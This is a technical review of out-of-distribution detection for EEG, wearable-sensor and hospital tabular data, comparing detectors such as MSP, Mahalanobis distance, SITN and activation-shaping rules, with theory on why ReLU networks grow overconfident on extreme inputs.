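| Dataset | People | Recordings per class | Classification | Softmax | kNN | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNCI2014 | 9 | 144 | 83.7 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 59.7 |
| Schirrmeister2017 | 12 | 120 | 95.8 | 54.5 | 52.8 | 73.7 |
| Stieger2021 | 62 | 450 | 91.2 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 67.9 |

Within each dataset, the softmax score detected the new movement better for people whose known movements were easier to classify, with a correlation of 0.77 in Stieger2021. But an accurate classifier did not guarantee good detection. The classifiers for Schirrmeister2017 were the most accurate of all, and softmax detection there was barely above chance. For some people, classification reached 95% while detection fell below 50%.

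Monte Carlo dropout performed best overall among the seven detectors. A method based on distances to class centres had the worst median, at 46.3%. ReAct brought no consistent improvement.

Mulder and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to noise. EEG varies a lot even when someone repeats the same movement, so a classifier is often uncertain about familiar classes, and the scores for those classes overlap with the scores for the new class. The type of movement also matters. In Stieger2021, rest and two-handed movement were easier to detect as new classes than one-handed movement, perhaps because they differ more from the other classes.

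Accuracy is a less dependable guide to detection performance on images than on time series. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers that differed only in training method, and accuracy was an unreliable indicator of detection performance. In the time-series studies, the classifiers also differ in their data. A noisy dataset can lower both accuracy and detection performance without either causing the other, so making a classifier more accurate through better training may not improve its detection.

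### Technical faults in hospital EEG

Bomatter and Gouk (2026) used two much larger datasets in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*. TUAB contains hospital recordings from more than 2,300 people, which neurologists labelled as normal or abnormal. CAUEEG covers 1,122 people with normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. The researchers trained classifiers on two-second segments from 19 electrodes, then altered the test segments in ways that an incorrect setting or a misplaced cable could cause.

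They compared confidence-based detectors, ASH and Mahalanobis distance with several density-based detectors, which use a generative model that learns to turn random noise into realistic EEG. Running the model backwards turns a recording into noise and also gives the recording's likelihood, or how probable it is under the model. Signal in the Noise (SITN), a detector that Bomatter and Gouk had developed with a colleague, checks whether that noise has the bell-shaped distribution used in training. The table gives AUROCs on TUAB, in percent.

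| Change to the recording | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Likelihood | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 38.3 | 45.1 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 98.9 |
| All channels shuffled | 52.6 | 39.1 | 77.5 | 82.3 | 94.2 |
| Voltages measured against a different electrode | 51.7 | 43.5 | 85.1 | 95.0 | 99.8 |
| Slow waves removed (below 8 Hz) | 44.6 | 68.4 | 28.5 | 36.7 | 87.2 |
| Fast waves removed (above 15 Hz) | 51.1 | 53.6 | 54.1 | 1.6 | 99.0 |

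MSP and energy are mostly near chance, with no consistent pattern as the changes become more severe. Their results can also reverse between datasets. MSP reached 75.2% on TUAB when each channel recorded the difference between two neighbouring electrodes, but only 42.6% on CAUEEG. ASH ranged from 46% to 72% on TUAB. None of the detectors had OOD examples for tuning.

Mahalanobis distance does fairly well with shuffled channels and reaches an AUROC of 92.5% on CAUEEG for one change of reference electrode. But when slow waves are missing, it scores the altered recordings as more familiar than the originals, with an AUROC of 28.5% on TUAB and 15.3% on CAUEEG. Its success on other faults with the same classifier did not predict this failure.

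Likelihood, by contrast, fails because the generative model gives smooth signals a high probability. The most probable segments in the data are completely flat. Removing fast waves or using the wrong sampling rate makes the signal smoother, so the model gives the altered recordings a higher probability. Image models likewise give simple pictures a high probability.

The confidence-based detectors remain near chance even with the full training set, so a lack of data doesn't explain why they fail here. Bomatter and Gouk also tried smaller sets, down to 125 segments from 25 people, with the incorrect sampling rate as the OOD test. SITN outperformed the confidence-based detectors at every size. Bomatter and Gouk are two of SITN's developers, although their training and test procedures did not give it access to OOD examples.

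MSP was still useful for predicting errors on ordinary recordings. The TUAB classifier was correct on 80.5% of unaltered segments, and rejecting the roughly 12% with a low MSP raised its accuracy to 83.8%. But when half the test data had the wrong sampling rate, overall accuracy fell to 67.5%, and filtering by MSP raised it only to 69.3%. Filtering by SITN raised it to 80.7% by rejecting about half the data, nearly all of it altered. Using both detectors raised accuracy to 84.1%.

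A smaller test on BNCI2014 shows the same difference between individual people. The researchers trained a classifier on one person's data and applied it to the other eight people. Accuracy fell considerably for six of them, and only SITN clearly separated the original person from all the others. MSP correctly gave low OOD scores to the two people for whom the classifier worked best, but it gave the third-lowest score to someone for whom the classifier did worse than guessing.

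### What is particular to time series?

The sampling rate determines how much time a set of readings covers. Two hundred readings cover two seconds at 100 Hz but only one second at 200 Hz. If a network trained on 100 Hz data receives 200 Hz data, every wave appears half as fast as it really is. Bomatter and Gouk say that such mismatches are surprisingly common in practice.

Amplitude also causes problems, because it can depend on the device, its position on the body and the strength of a movement. A larger signal could mean a new activity, a loose sensor or a different person.

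Signals also change over time. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DIVERSIFY*, found that recordings of one person making one gesture can fall into several distinct groups. Sensor drift could have a similar effect by changing the readings within a class. If the training data contain only part of this variation, a detector may give ordinary recordings high OOD scores, which makes truly unfamiliar ones harder to pick out.

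Gungor and colleagues add that many signals have repeating patterns, or seasonality, at several timescales, such as the daily and weekly cycles in road traffic. They don't vary seasonality in their experiments, so its effect on the detectors remains a hypothesis.

It is also less obvious how to augment time series than images. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a small shift or a change in brightness, and image networks can learn to ignore such changes. But reversing a recording of someone sitting down makes it resemble someone standing up. Adding noise may be harmless in recordings of large arm movements but may hide the differences between faint brain signals. This may be why the best augmentation varied so much between the datasets in *TS-OOD*.

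### Detectors that use the order of the readings

Several methods use the structure that image detectors ignore. *TS-OOD* did not include the three described here, so it is unclear how they would compare with deep feature modelling on the same tests.

Seasonal ratio scoring, the method that Belkhouja and colleagues proposed, assumes that every class has a typical pattern, such as the shape of a heartbeat. It extracts this pattern S from the training recordings of each class. For a new recording x, it takes the classifier's predicted class ŷ and subtracts that class's pattern, which leaves the remainder r = x − S. Two generative models then estimate how probable the recording and the remainder are:

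SR(x) = p(x | ŷ) / p(r | ŷ)

For familiar recordings, this ratio should be close to its average in the training data. The detector flags an input if the ratio is much higher or lower. An optional first step shifts or stretches recordings so their patterns line up.

On one EEG dataset, alignment raised the AUROC from 75% to 90% against recordings from other EEG datasets, but the likelihood from a single generative model already scored 88% to 89%. On PenDigits, whose series have only eight time steps, seasonal ratio scoring reached about 70% against other motion datasets, while likelihood regret, a method from image research, scored 100%. Some OOD recordings were also padded with zeros to fit the model, which could have made them easier to recognise.

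Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, trained a network to identify how a signal had been altered, for instance by reversing it or filtering out certain frequencies. They expected the network to make more mistakes on unfamiliar signals. To judge whether an error is unusually large, CODiT compares it with errors on separate ID recordings:

p = (number of ID errors at least as large + 1) / (number of ID recordings + 1)

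If two of 99 ID errors are at least as large as the new one, p is 3/100. CODiT repeats this with several random alterations, combines the p-values and flags the input if the result is below a chosen threshold, such as 5%. In theory, this keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the threshold. But the guarantee requires new ordinary recordings to follow the same distribution as the comparison set, which may not hold for a new person or device. It also doesn't limit how many OOD inputs the detector misses.

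Kaur and colleagues tested CODiT on walking patterns, with healthy people as ID data and 27 patients with neurodegenerative diseases as OOD data. CODiT reached an AUROC of 86.7%, compared with 76.2% for a one-class SVM. The healthy group had only 16 people, five of whom were in the test set. With a shorter window, CODiT did worse than the SVM at detecting patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, scoring 68.6% against 78.3%.

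Diversify changes the classifier's training instead of the score. It divides the training data into hidden groups that differ as much as possible, then trains the network to recognise the class without relying on those differences. Afterwards, Lu and colleagues apply MSP or Mahalanobis distance as usual. They tested it on new classes of gesture, activity and emotional state, mostly with people who were not in the training data. Even the ID test recordings were thus partly unfamiliar. These are the average AUROCs in percent:

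| Test | Ordinary training, MSP | Ordinary training, Mahalanobis | Diversify, MSP | Diversify, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC-HAD, activities | 15.5 | 98.7 | 37.5 | 99.6 |
| PAMAP2, activities | 46.0 | 74.6 | 75.0 | 90.4 |
| DSADS, activities | 66.8 | 65.5 | 82.4 | 93.9 |
| DSADS, new sensor position | 42.2 | 87.9 | 54.6 | 91.9 |
| EMG, hand gestures | 54.9 | 49.3 | 70.8 | 78.4 |
| WESAD, stress | 49.7 | 59.7 | 77.2 | 88.7 |

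Diversify improves every result in the table. Its lead may be partly due to tuning, since Lu and colleagues chose the number of hidden groups that gave the best OOD performance. A user without OOD examples could not choose the number this way.

With ordinary training, a detector from image research can work very well on wearables. Mahalanobis distance almost perfectly separates the new activities in USC-HAD and also works for a new sensor position in DSADS. But it performs at chance level on the hand gestures, which come from sensors that record muscle activity in the forearm. *Hi-OSCAR* (2025), which proposes a classifier for human activities, however, cites a study by Boyer and colleagues that found current post-hoc detectors ineffective for activity recognition.

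USC-HAD also has the most strongly reversed MSP score in these studies, 15.5%. Its data come from a motion sensor on the hip, and the held-out activities are running and jumping. These probably produce larger accelerations than most of the ten activities in the training data, such as walking or sitting. If so, the classifier becomes more confident as the readings grow, as the plain networks did with corrupted hospital values. Lu and colleagues attribute MSP's weakness to overconfidence, but they did not test whether the size of the accelerations causes that overconfidence.

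## Why can an extreme input value make a classifier more confident?

On the corrupted hospital records, the plain network grew more confident as the wrong value became larger. The same may have happened with the recordings of running and jumping. The main explanation is mathematical, and it starts from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which many networks use. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

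ReLU(t) = max(0, t)

Far from the training data, the logits of a network built from such units change linearly as the input moves farther in a fixed direction. If one logit rises faster than the others, its lead keeps growing, and softmax gives that class a probability close to 1.

### From a large value to near-certainty

A toy network with one input variable x, two ReLU units and two classes shows each step. Suppose the difference between its two logits is

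d(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x) − 0.2·ReLU(x + 2.5)

Each unit is either on or off, depending on x. When x is above 0, both are on and d = 0.3x − 0.5. Between −2.5 and 0, only the unit with the weight of −0.2 is on, so d = −0.2x − 0.5. Below −2.5, both are off and d is 0. The network is therefore affine in each of three regions, meaning its output there is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The larger of the two probabilities is 1/(1 + exp(−|d|)).

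| x | Logit difference d | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −0.3 | 0.57 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 29.5 | nearly 1 |

If someone misplaces the decimal point and records a value of 1 as 10, the network switches to the other class and its confidence rises from 55% to 92%. If they record it as 100, the network's confidence is nearly 100%.

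Larger networks behave in the same way. With N units there are at most 2ᴺ combinations of on and off, so the number of regions is finite. Within each region the logits are z = Vx + a, where the matrix V contains the slope of every logit with respect to every input variable. Each region is also convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. An input that moves outwards along a straight line therefore cannot return to a region it has left. Because there are finitely many regions, the input must eventually stay in one that extends to infinity, where every logit changes at a constant rate.

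*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this argument to prove that confidence approaches 100% as all input variables grow by the same factor. The proof holds for almost any starting point and also covers convolutional and residual networks, pooling, and "leaky" ReLUs, which let a fraction of each negative number through.

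The condition is that no two classes have identical slopes for all variables within a region. The toy network violates it for inputs below −2.5, where the difference between the two logits is constant and the confidence stays at 50%. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine such a region in a normally trained network, unless the network's output is constant anyway.

A typing error usually affects one value, not the whole record. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the proof to this case. When only one input variable is multiplied by a growing factor, the input again ends up in one unbounded region. The proof requires every logit in that region to depend on every input variable, so V may not contain any zeros. The original value must also be nonzero, since multiplying zero does not change it.

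### A fixed score need not be a confident one

Under these conditions, Ulmer and Cinà prove that the prediction approaches a limit as the value increases. To prove that this limit is full confidence, they also assume that no two logits have the same slope for the scaled variable. If two of three logits rise equally fast and the third rises more slowly, the third class's probability approaches zero, but the other two probabilities keep a fixed ratio. If that ratio is 60 to 40, the maximum probability approaches 60% rather than 100%, however large the input error.

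The difference matters most for ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Ulmer and Cinà prove that if each network meets the condition on V, four measures of uncertainty converge to fixed values for these methods. The measures are the maximum softmax probability, the variance of the class probabilities, the entropy of the average prediction, and mutual information, which measures disagreement between the predictions.

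But the proof doesn't determine what those fixed values are. Suppose five networks each become certain about a corrupted record. If all five predict death, their disagreement is zero and the record looks familiar. If three predict death and two predict survival, the average predicted probability of death is 60% and the mutual information is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of one. That would be a strong warning, and it would also be fixed. The networks in an ordinary ensemble learn from the same data, so they will often agree on whether a high value is a bad sign. Training that makes the networks more diverse could make them agree less often, which would be consistent with the anchored ensemble's better results on corrupted records.

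Ulmer and Cinà nevertheless conclude that these methods cannot detect OOD inputs reliably, because the methods extend their level of certainty from familiar regions to unfamiliar ones. This warning is reasonable but goes beyond the theorem, since a fixed score causes a detector to fail only if ordinary inputs receive similar or higher scores. Ulmer and Cinà also say that the link between the fixed level and the diversity of the networks still needs study.

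Plots of a simple two-variable problem show where the conditions fail. For one network, about 6.3% of the plotted points had a zero in V, and all of these points lay in a single outer region. Confidence also stays low along a decision boundary, the line on which two classes are equally likely. Most straight paths eventually move far from this line, but a path parallel to it stays at the same distance.

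### With two classes, only the gap counts

MSP has even less to work with when there are only two classes, as in the prediction of hospital deaths. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the larger exponential gives

max p = 1 / (1 + exp(−|z₁ − z₂|))

MSP therefore ranks inputs only by the size of the gap between the logits, regardless of which class is predicted. The entropy of a single network's prediction also depends only on this gap, so it gives the same ranking.

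Temperature scaling leaves this ranking unchanged because it shrinks every gap between the logits by the same factor. Dividing the logits by T = 10 lowers the toy network's confidence from nearly 100% to 95% at x = 100, and from 92% to 56% at x = 10. In the corruption test, Azizmalayeri and colleagues report identical AUROCs for MSP with and without temperature scaling on the ResNet and the FT-Transformer. On the MLP, the AUROCs differ by at most 0.2 points, perhaps because the computer rounds probabilities close to 1.

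With more than two classes, temperature can change the ranking. For example, without scaling, an input with logits of 3, 2 and −5 has a maximum probability of 73%, and one with logits of 3, 1 and 1 has a maximum of 79%. At T = 10, these fall to 42% and 38%, so the order reverses. Tuning the temperature can therefore help on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and still be useless for a two-class prediction such as death or survival.

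Energy and the maximum logit also depend on the level of the logits, so the argument about the gap doesn't apply to them. For positive x, the toy network could have logits of 0.15x − 0.25 and −0.15x + 0.25, or of −0.1x and −0.4x + 0.5. Both versions have the same gap at every x, and therefore the same MSP. At x = 1 they also have the same energy, −0.70. At x = 100, the energy is −14.75 in the first version, where one logit rises, and +10 in the second, where both fall. Since a higher energy means "more likely OOD", energy would catch the error only in the second version.

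Hein and colleagues write that techniques working on the classifier's output cannot recognise such inputs. This is true of the probabilities when they converge to certainty, but for a score based on the logits it depends on whether at least one logit rises. Training does little to determine whether one does, because adding the same amount to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. This may be one reason why the energy score on the hospital ResNet varied by 27 points between training runs when detecting patients from the other database.

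### Pixels have limits, but many table values do not

Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers makes little sense for photographs, because pixel values are bounded. They usually lie between 0 and 255, and image software often rescales them to between 0 and 1, so no camera fault can produce a value of 1,000 on either scale. Hein and colleagues therefore point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Networks can still be overconfident about strange pictures, such as random noise, but for other reasons.

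A table column often has no maximum value. A weight entered in grams instead of kilograms is 1,000 times too large, and a glucose value in milligrams per decilitre is about 18 times the value in millimoles per litre. Sensors have a maximum reading, but the training recordings may cover only a small part of that range.

Most neural networks for tables receive standardised values, and it might seem that this solves the problem. With μ as the mean of the training data and σ as their standard deviation, the standardised value is

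z = (x − μ) / σ

Standardisation puts kilograms and heartbeats per minute on a comparable scale, but it doesn't limit new values. If patients weigh 80 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 20 kg, a weight of 90 kg becomes 0.5. If a nurse enters the same weight in grams, it becomes 4,496. By contrast, a pixel with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 can't exceed 2, the value for pure white.

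### What did the corruption tests multiply?

An error of a factor k in the original value changes the standardised value from z to

z′ = kz + (k − 1)·μ/σ

Multiplying the standardised value z by k gives only kz, which can be very different from the result of multiplying the raw value by k and then standardising it. Suppose blood pH has a mean of 7.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and a patient's pH is 7.41, so z is 0.1. Writing 74.1 instead of 7.41 gives a standardised value of 667, whereas multiplying z by ten gives 1, which corresponds to an ordinary pH of 7.5.

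It therefore matters whether the intensive-care studies multiplied the values before or after standardising them. The test first appeared in *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data*, by the same group (Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti, 2020), who rescaled 30 randomly chosen columns of their MIMIC-III data one at a time. They describe all 714 columns as standardised, and Ulmer and colleagues say the same of theirs. This suggests that both multiplied standardised values, although neither paper states this outright. Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not say whether they multiplied before or after standardising.

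If they did so afterwards, a factor of ten is a harder test than it seems. Values near the mean lie near zero, and ten times almost nothing is still very little. For a variable with a standard normal distribution, the AUROC of a detector that uses only the magnitude of the altered column is

AUROC = (2/π)·arctan(k)

No detector that uses only this column can do better. The table compares this limit with the local outlier factor, which detected a tenfold error in eICU best.

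| Factor k | Limit for one normal variable | Altered values still within two standard deviations | Local outlier factor, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.7% | 15.9% | 84.4% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 1.6% | 89.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 90.5% |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues regard tenfold errors as clearly different from ordinary data, and take the modest scores as a sign that detectors have much room to improve. But nearly one in six normally distributed values would not look clearly different in the altered column. Other columns might still reveal the error, for instance if the maximum heart rate no longer fits the mean, but a detector has to notice this among hundreds of columns. At a factor of ten, the four best density-based detectors score between 76% and 84% on the two databases, which is less disappointing against a limit of 94% than against 100%.

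The scores give mixed evidence about whether the researchers multiplied the values before or after standardising them. Multiplying the original heart rates or pH values by ten would already put them far outside the normal range, so good detectors should hardly improve when the factor rises to 100. The local outlier factor improves by five points, which suggests that the researchers multiplied standardised values.

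However, the AUROC levels off at 90.5%. If a share q of the altered records are identical to the originals, the AUROC cannot exceed 1 − q/2, so a ceiling of 90.5% would correspond to about 19% unchanged records. Exact zeros are common in raw data. For instance, the standard deviation is zero when a patient has only one measurement. Zeros are rare after standardising, except where researchers filled gaps with the mean, as Ulmer and colleagues did. Azizmalayeri and colleagues dropped patients with gaps, so it remains uncertain whether they altered the records before or after standardising.

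### Would a simple range check be enough?

A hospital can detect impossible values, such as a weight of 90,000 kg or a pH of 74, with a range check instead of a neural network. The check compares each value with fixed limits before the classifier receives it. It can catch most errors of a factor of 1,000, and its result doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence. For such gross errors, the range check is the better tool. MSP's failure on these records shows that the classifier's confidence can't serve as a backup to the range check.

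Range checks can miss smaller errors. A dangerously low glucose level of 50 mg/dL and a dangerously high one of 500 both occur in intensive care. If someone types 500 instead of 50, no sensible limit will catch the error, even though the right treatment is completely different. Range checks also miss impossible combinations. A systolic blood pressure of 80 and a diastolic pressure of 95 are each possible, but they can't occur together because systolic pressure is by definition the higher of the two.

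New groups of patients pose a similar problem. Ulmer and colleagues expect a changed population to appear as a new combination of values more often than as a shift in one variable. Meijerink and colleagues attribute this to bodily functions influencing one another and hospitals changing their treatments. Each value may be normal for some patient in the training data, even if no patient had all of them together.

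Narrower limits would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms. Ulmer and colleagues used 588 columns. If the limits for each column excluded 0.1% of ordinary patients, and the columns were independent, about 44% of those patients would trigger at least one alarm. The real figure would be lower, since many of the columns summarise the same measurements. Checking the original readings before computing the summaries would require fewer checks.

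Another option is clipping, which replaces every value beyond a limit, such as five standard deviations from the mean, with the limit itself. This bounds the input space, so confidence can no longer grow indefinitely. If the toy network clips x at 5, its confidence never exceeds 73% for positive x. But that is higher than its 55% confidence at the correct value of 1, so MSP would still score the corrupted record as more familiar.

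Clipping can also hide the problem, because values of five and 5,000 standard deviations look identical afterwards, including to a distance-based detector that runs later. The classifier then makes a prediction from a value that is still wrong but no longer extreme. A system that clips its inputs should therefore record when it does so and treat each case as an alarm.

### Do other activation functions behave differently?

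Many newer networks use the GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU:

GELU(t) = t·Φ(t)

The GELU activation function is tΦ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows that, much like the ReLU, the GELU grows without limit for large positive inputs and approaches zero for large negative ones. But the GELU is curved in between, so a GELU network doesn't consist of a finite number of affine regions and the original proof doesn't apply. Ulmer and Cinà left this case open.

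*Exactness at Inference* (2026) calls the extension to smooth functions "not automatic" and measures a GELU network as an example. The network's output grew without limit on both sides, although a single GELU unit is flat on one side. One likely reason is that a network can contain units facing in either direction. The result suggests that GELU networks can have the same problem, but it comes from one network and is not a proof about classifiers.

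If the last hidden layer uses the tanh function, the logits cannot grow indefinitely, because tanh always stays between −1 and 1. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) tested two-class networks at distances of up to 1,000 from the centre of the data. With tanh, the average probability levelled off at around 0.8 instead of 1. On one of the two datasets, most methods did not become distinctly more uncertain for OOD data, and the one that did gave very different estimates in different directions. On the other, ensembles became much more uncertain with distance when they had enough training data.

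Layer normalisation also limits growth. For each input, it subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Activations of 1 and 3 become −1 and 1, and so do activations of 1,000 and 3,000, so multiplying the activations by 1,000 doesn't change the result. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, whatever the training data. The result covers almost all popular activation functions, including GELU. They also prove that, without the layer, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs for ReLU and similar functions.

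Their theorem concerns networks that predict a number, but they also tested ordinary networks with two layers of 128 units. Outside the training range, the outputs of the plain networks continued in a straight line, while the outputs of those with layer normalisation soon levelled off. A classifier with bounded logits can still be very confident, because with two classes a gap of only 5 between the logits gives a probability above 99%.

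This could help explain the hospital results. The FT-Transformer, like most transformers, contains layer normalisation, and its MSP scores improved as the error grew. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute the improvement to the attention mechanism, but layer normalisation is another possible cause, and testing the transformer without it would help separate the two. Their ResNet uses batch normalisation, which doesn't have the same effect. At prediction time, batch normalisation shifts and rescales activations by constants learned from the training data, so the network remains affine within each region and the proof still applies.

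### Networks built to lose confidence

Some classifiers become less confident far from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove this for radial basis function networks, which base their logits on the input's closeness to stored examples. Each example's influence fades with distance, so all the logits approach zero and each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

One proposed method for ordinary image networks trains them on random noise and rewards low confidence on it. The noise can cover the bounded range of pixel values, but table columns without limits have no such range unless the inputs are clipped first.

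Another approach is to treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that this can be enough to limit confidence far from the data, because the average logit and its uncertainty grow at the same rate there and their ratio levels off. But *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that the limit is not necessarily 50% for a two-class problem, so a corrupted record could still get a higher confidence than an ordinary patient whose outcome is hard to predict.

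*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose score grows faster than the others as the input moves away from the training data. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines the classifier with a second network that estimates whether the input resembles the training data, and proves that the combined model's confidence drops for inputs far from that data. Both methods change the model or its training, so they are not post-hoc detectors.

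### How far does the explanation reach?

The theorems describe what happens in the limit, so they don't establish whether a factor of ten is large enough, and this can differ between networks. On eICU, MSP on the MLP was already below chance at a factor of ten. On the ResNet it was still near chance at that factor, at 49.4%, and fell to 35.1% only at a factor of 100.

They also cover only particular kinds of change, since Hein and colleagues multiply all variables by the same factor and Ulmer and Cinà multiply only one. A single wrong heart-rate reading fits neither case, because it raises the maximum a lot, the mean a little and the minimum not at all. But the reasoning about regions holds for any straight path, so a similar result should apply if these columns grow roughly in proportion.

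Categorical variables such as sex or type of admission cannot grow towards infinity, and Ulmer and Cinà say they need another kind of argument. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) add that many density models also struggle with categories because these have no natural order. They still recommend density models over classifier confidence for medical tables, partly because of the two theorems.

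The largest gap in the theorems is that they make no prediction about near-OOD patients, whose values lie among those of the training patients, far from any limit. Zadorozhny and colleagues consider these patients the more relevant group in practice. The theorems also do not prove why MSP rated eICU patients as more familiar than those from MIMIC-IV. The eICU patients may have more extreme values in some columns, which would fit the explanation, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues did not test this. Clipping every column to the range of the MIMIC-IV training data and repeating the comparison could test it. If the ranking stayed reversed, values outside that range could not be the cause.

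## Does the shape of the activations explain the failures?

Activation-shaping detectors alter the penultimate activations using rules that their designers chose by studying image networks. The evidence only partly supports the idea that these rules fail on tables because the activations look different there. Unusually large activations cause much of the reversed ranking on corrupted hospital records, and a correction that checks for them removes most of it. But some of the rules also fail on photographs when the network changes.

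### Four rules from image networks

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, recorded the penultimate activations of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For ordinary photographs, the average activation was almost the same for every unit. For OOD photographs it varied widely, and a few units had very high averages. ReAct therefore caps every activation at a constant c:

āⱼ = min(aⱼ, c)

The rule assumes that OOD activations vary more than ID activations and are skewed towards high values. The cap is a percentile of the activations on ID data. Sun and colleagues tested seven percentiles, using images of random noise as outliers, and chose the 90th, which was an activation of 1.0 on this network. This cap raised the energy score's average AUROC over four OOD datasets from 86.2% to 93.0%. With a cap at the 65th percentile, the average was 74.1%, worse than with no cap.

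*DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) removes weights from the last layer and leaves the activations unchanged. It ranks the weights by their contribution to a logit, for example the weight times its unit's average activation on ID data, and keeps only those with the largest contributions. Sun and Li assume that the unimportant weights mainly add noise to the logits of OOD inputs. The usual settings remove 70% of the weights on ImageNet and 90% on CIFAR.

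ASH keeps the large activations that ReAct would cap and sets the small ones to zero. It computes the cut-off separately for each input. One version, ASH-P, leaves the remaining activations unchanged. ASH-B gives them all the same value, and ASH-S multiplies them by exp(r), where

r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the activations kept)

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) argues that a modern network's activations contain far more than it needs for classification. Two versions of the paper's method, ASH-B and ASH-S, worked best on ImageNet when they removed 65% and 90% of the activations, respectively. On CIFAR-10, both worked best when they removed 95%.

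*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes SCALE, which multiplies all activations by exp(r) and removes none. The ratio r is close to 1 if a few units dominate and larger if many units are active. The paper assumes that activations follow a normal distribution before the ReLU, and that their mean is larger relative to their standard deviation for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. Under these assumptions, ID inputs get the larger factor. A normality test gave average p-values between 0.08 and 0.30 on six image datasets, which means only that it found no clear departure from a normal distribution. On ImageNet, detection improved as the percentile for r rose to 85.

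To compare the rules, suppose a layer has five units and one class's logit is the sum of their activations. An ordinary input produces (0.8, 0.9, 0.6, 1.2, 0.5), and an OOD input produces (0.2, 0, 4, 0.3, 0.1). With a cap of 1, ReAct changes them to (0.8, 0.9, 0.6, 1, 0.5) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.3, 0.1). ASH keeps the two largest activations, and SCALE uses the same two to calculate r.

| Rule | Logit, ordinary input | Logit, OOD input |
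|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| ASH-P | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| ASH-S | 14.1 | 12.5 |
| SCALE | 26.9 | 13.4 |

Without a rule to reshape the activations, the OOD input has a larger logit than the in-distribution input, so the energy score would rate it as more familiar. ReAct and SCALE correct this. Removing activations increases the difference, and ASH-S reverses it only because its scaling outweighs the removal.

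Xu and colleagues found the same on ImageNet, where removing activations without scaling steadily lowered the AUROC. But Djurisic and colleagues had raised the AUROC from 86.2% to 89.0% on a ResNet-50 by removing the lowest 60% of activations. The two groups used partly different OOD images, which may explain the disagreement.

### The rules depend on the network, even for images

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the rules on eight ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the average AUROC (%) over eight OOD datasets for four of them. ViT-B is a transformer. The two MLP-Mixers consist of fully connected layers but first divide the image into patches, so they differ from the plain MLP used for hospital records.

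| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | MLP-Mixer-B | MLP-Mixer-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.3 | 77.4 | 80.3 | 79.9 |
| Energy | 81.0 | 67.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| DICE | 83.6 | 71.3 | 80.6 | 80.8 |
| ReAct | 86.5 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| ASH-B | 88.6 | 46.7 | 21.7 | 83.2 |
| ASH-S | 90.3 | 18.5 | 33.9 | 19.3 |

ASH-S is the best detector on the ResNet-50 but reverses the ranking on the other three networks. ASH-B scores 21.7% on one MLP-Mixer and 83.2% on a larger version of the same design. ReAct is more consistent across networks, although it does slightly worse than plain energy on the MLP-Mixers. Zhao and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, so some of these failures might disappear if the settings were tuned for each network.

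To find the best possible rule, they also divided the range of activation values into 100 intervals and gave each interval its own multiplier θₖ. Iₖ is the part of the largest logit that comes from activations in interval k, and they chose the multipliers to make the sum of θₖIₖ as different as possible between ID and OOD inputs. On the ResNet-50, the best multipliers shrink large activations, much as ReAct does, but reverse the sign of small ones.

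OOD examples are usually unavailable, so Zhao and colleagues dropped the OOD part of the calculation. The solution is then the average ID contribution, rescaled to a fixed length:

θ* = √K · E[I] / ‖E[I]‖

Here K is the number of intervals. This rule averages 83.2% over the eight networks, compared with 81.3% for ReAct and 38.3% for ASH-S. On three CIFAR-10 classifiers, however, it averages 88.3%, below plain energy at 91.2%. The other activation-shaping rules also do worse than energy there, so these rules seem poorly suited to small datasets, even when the data are photographs.

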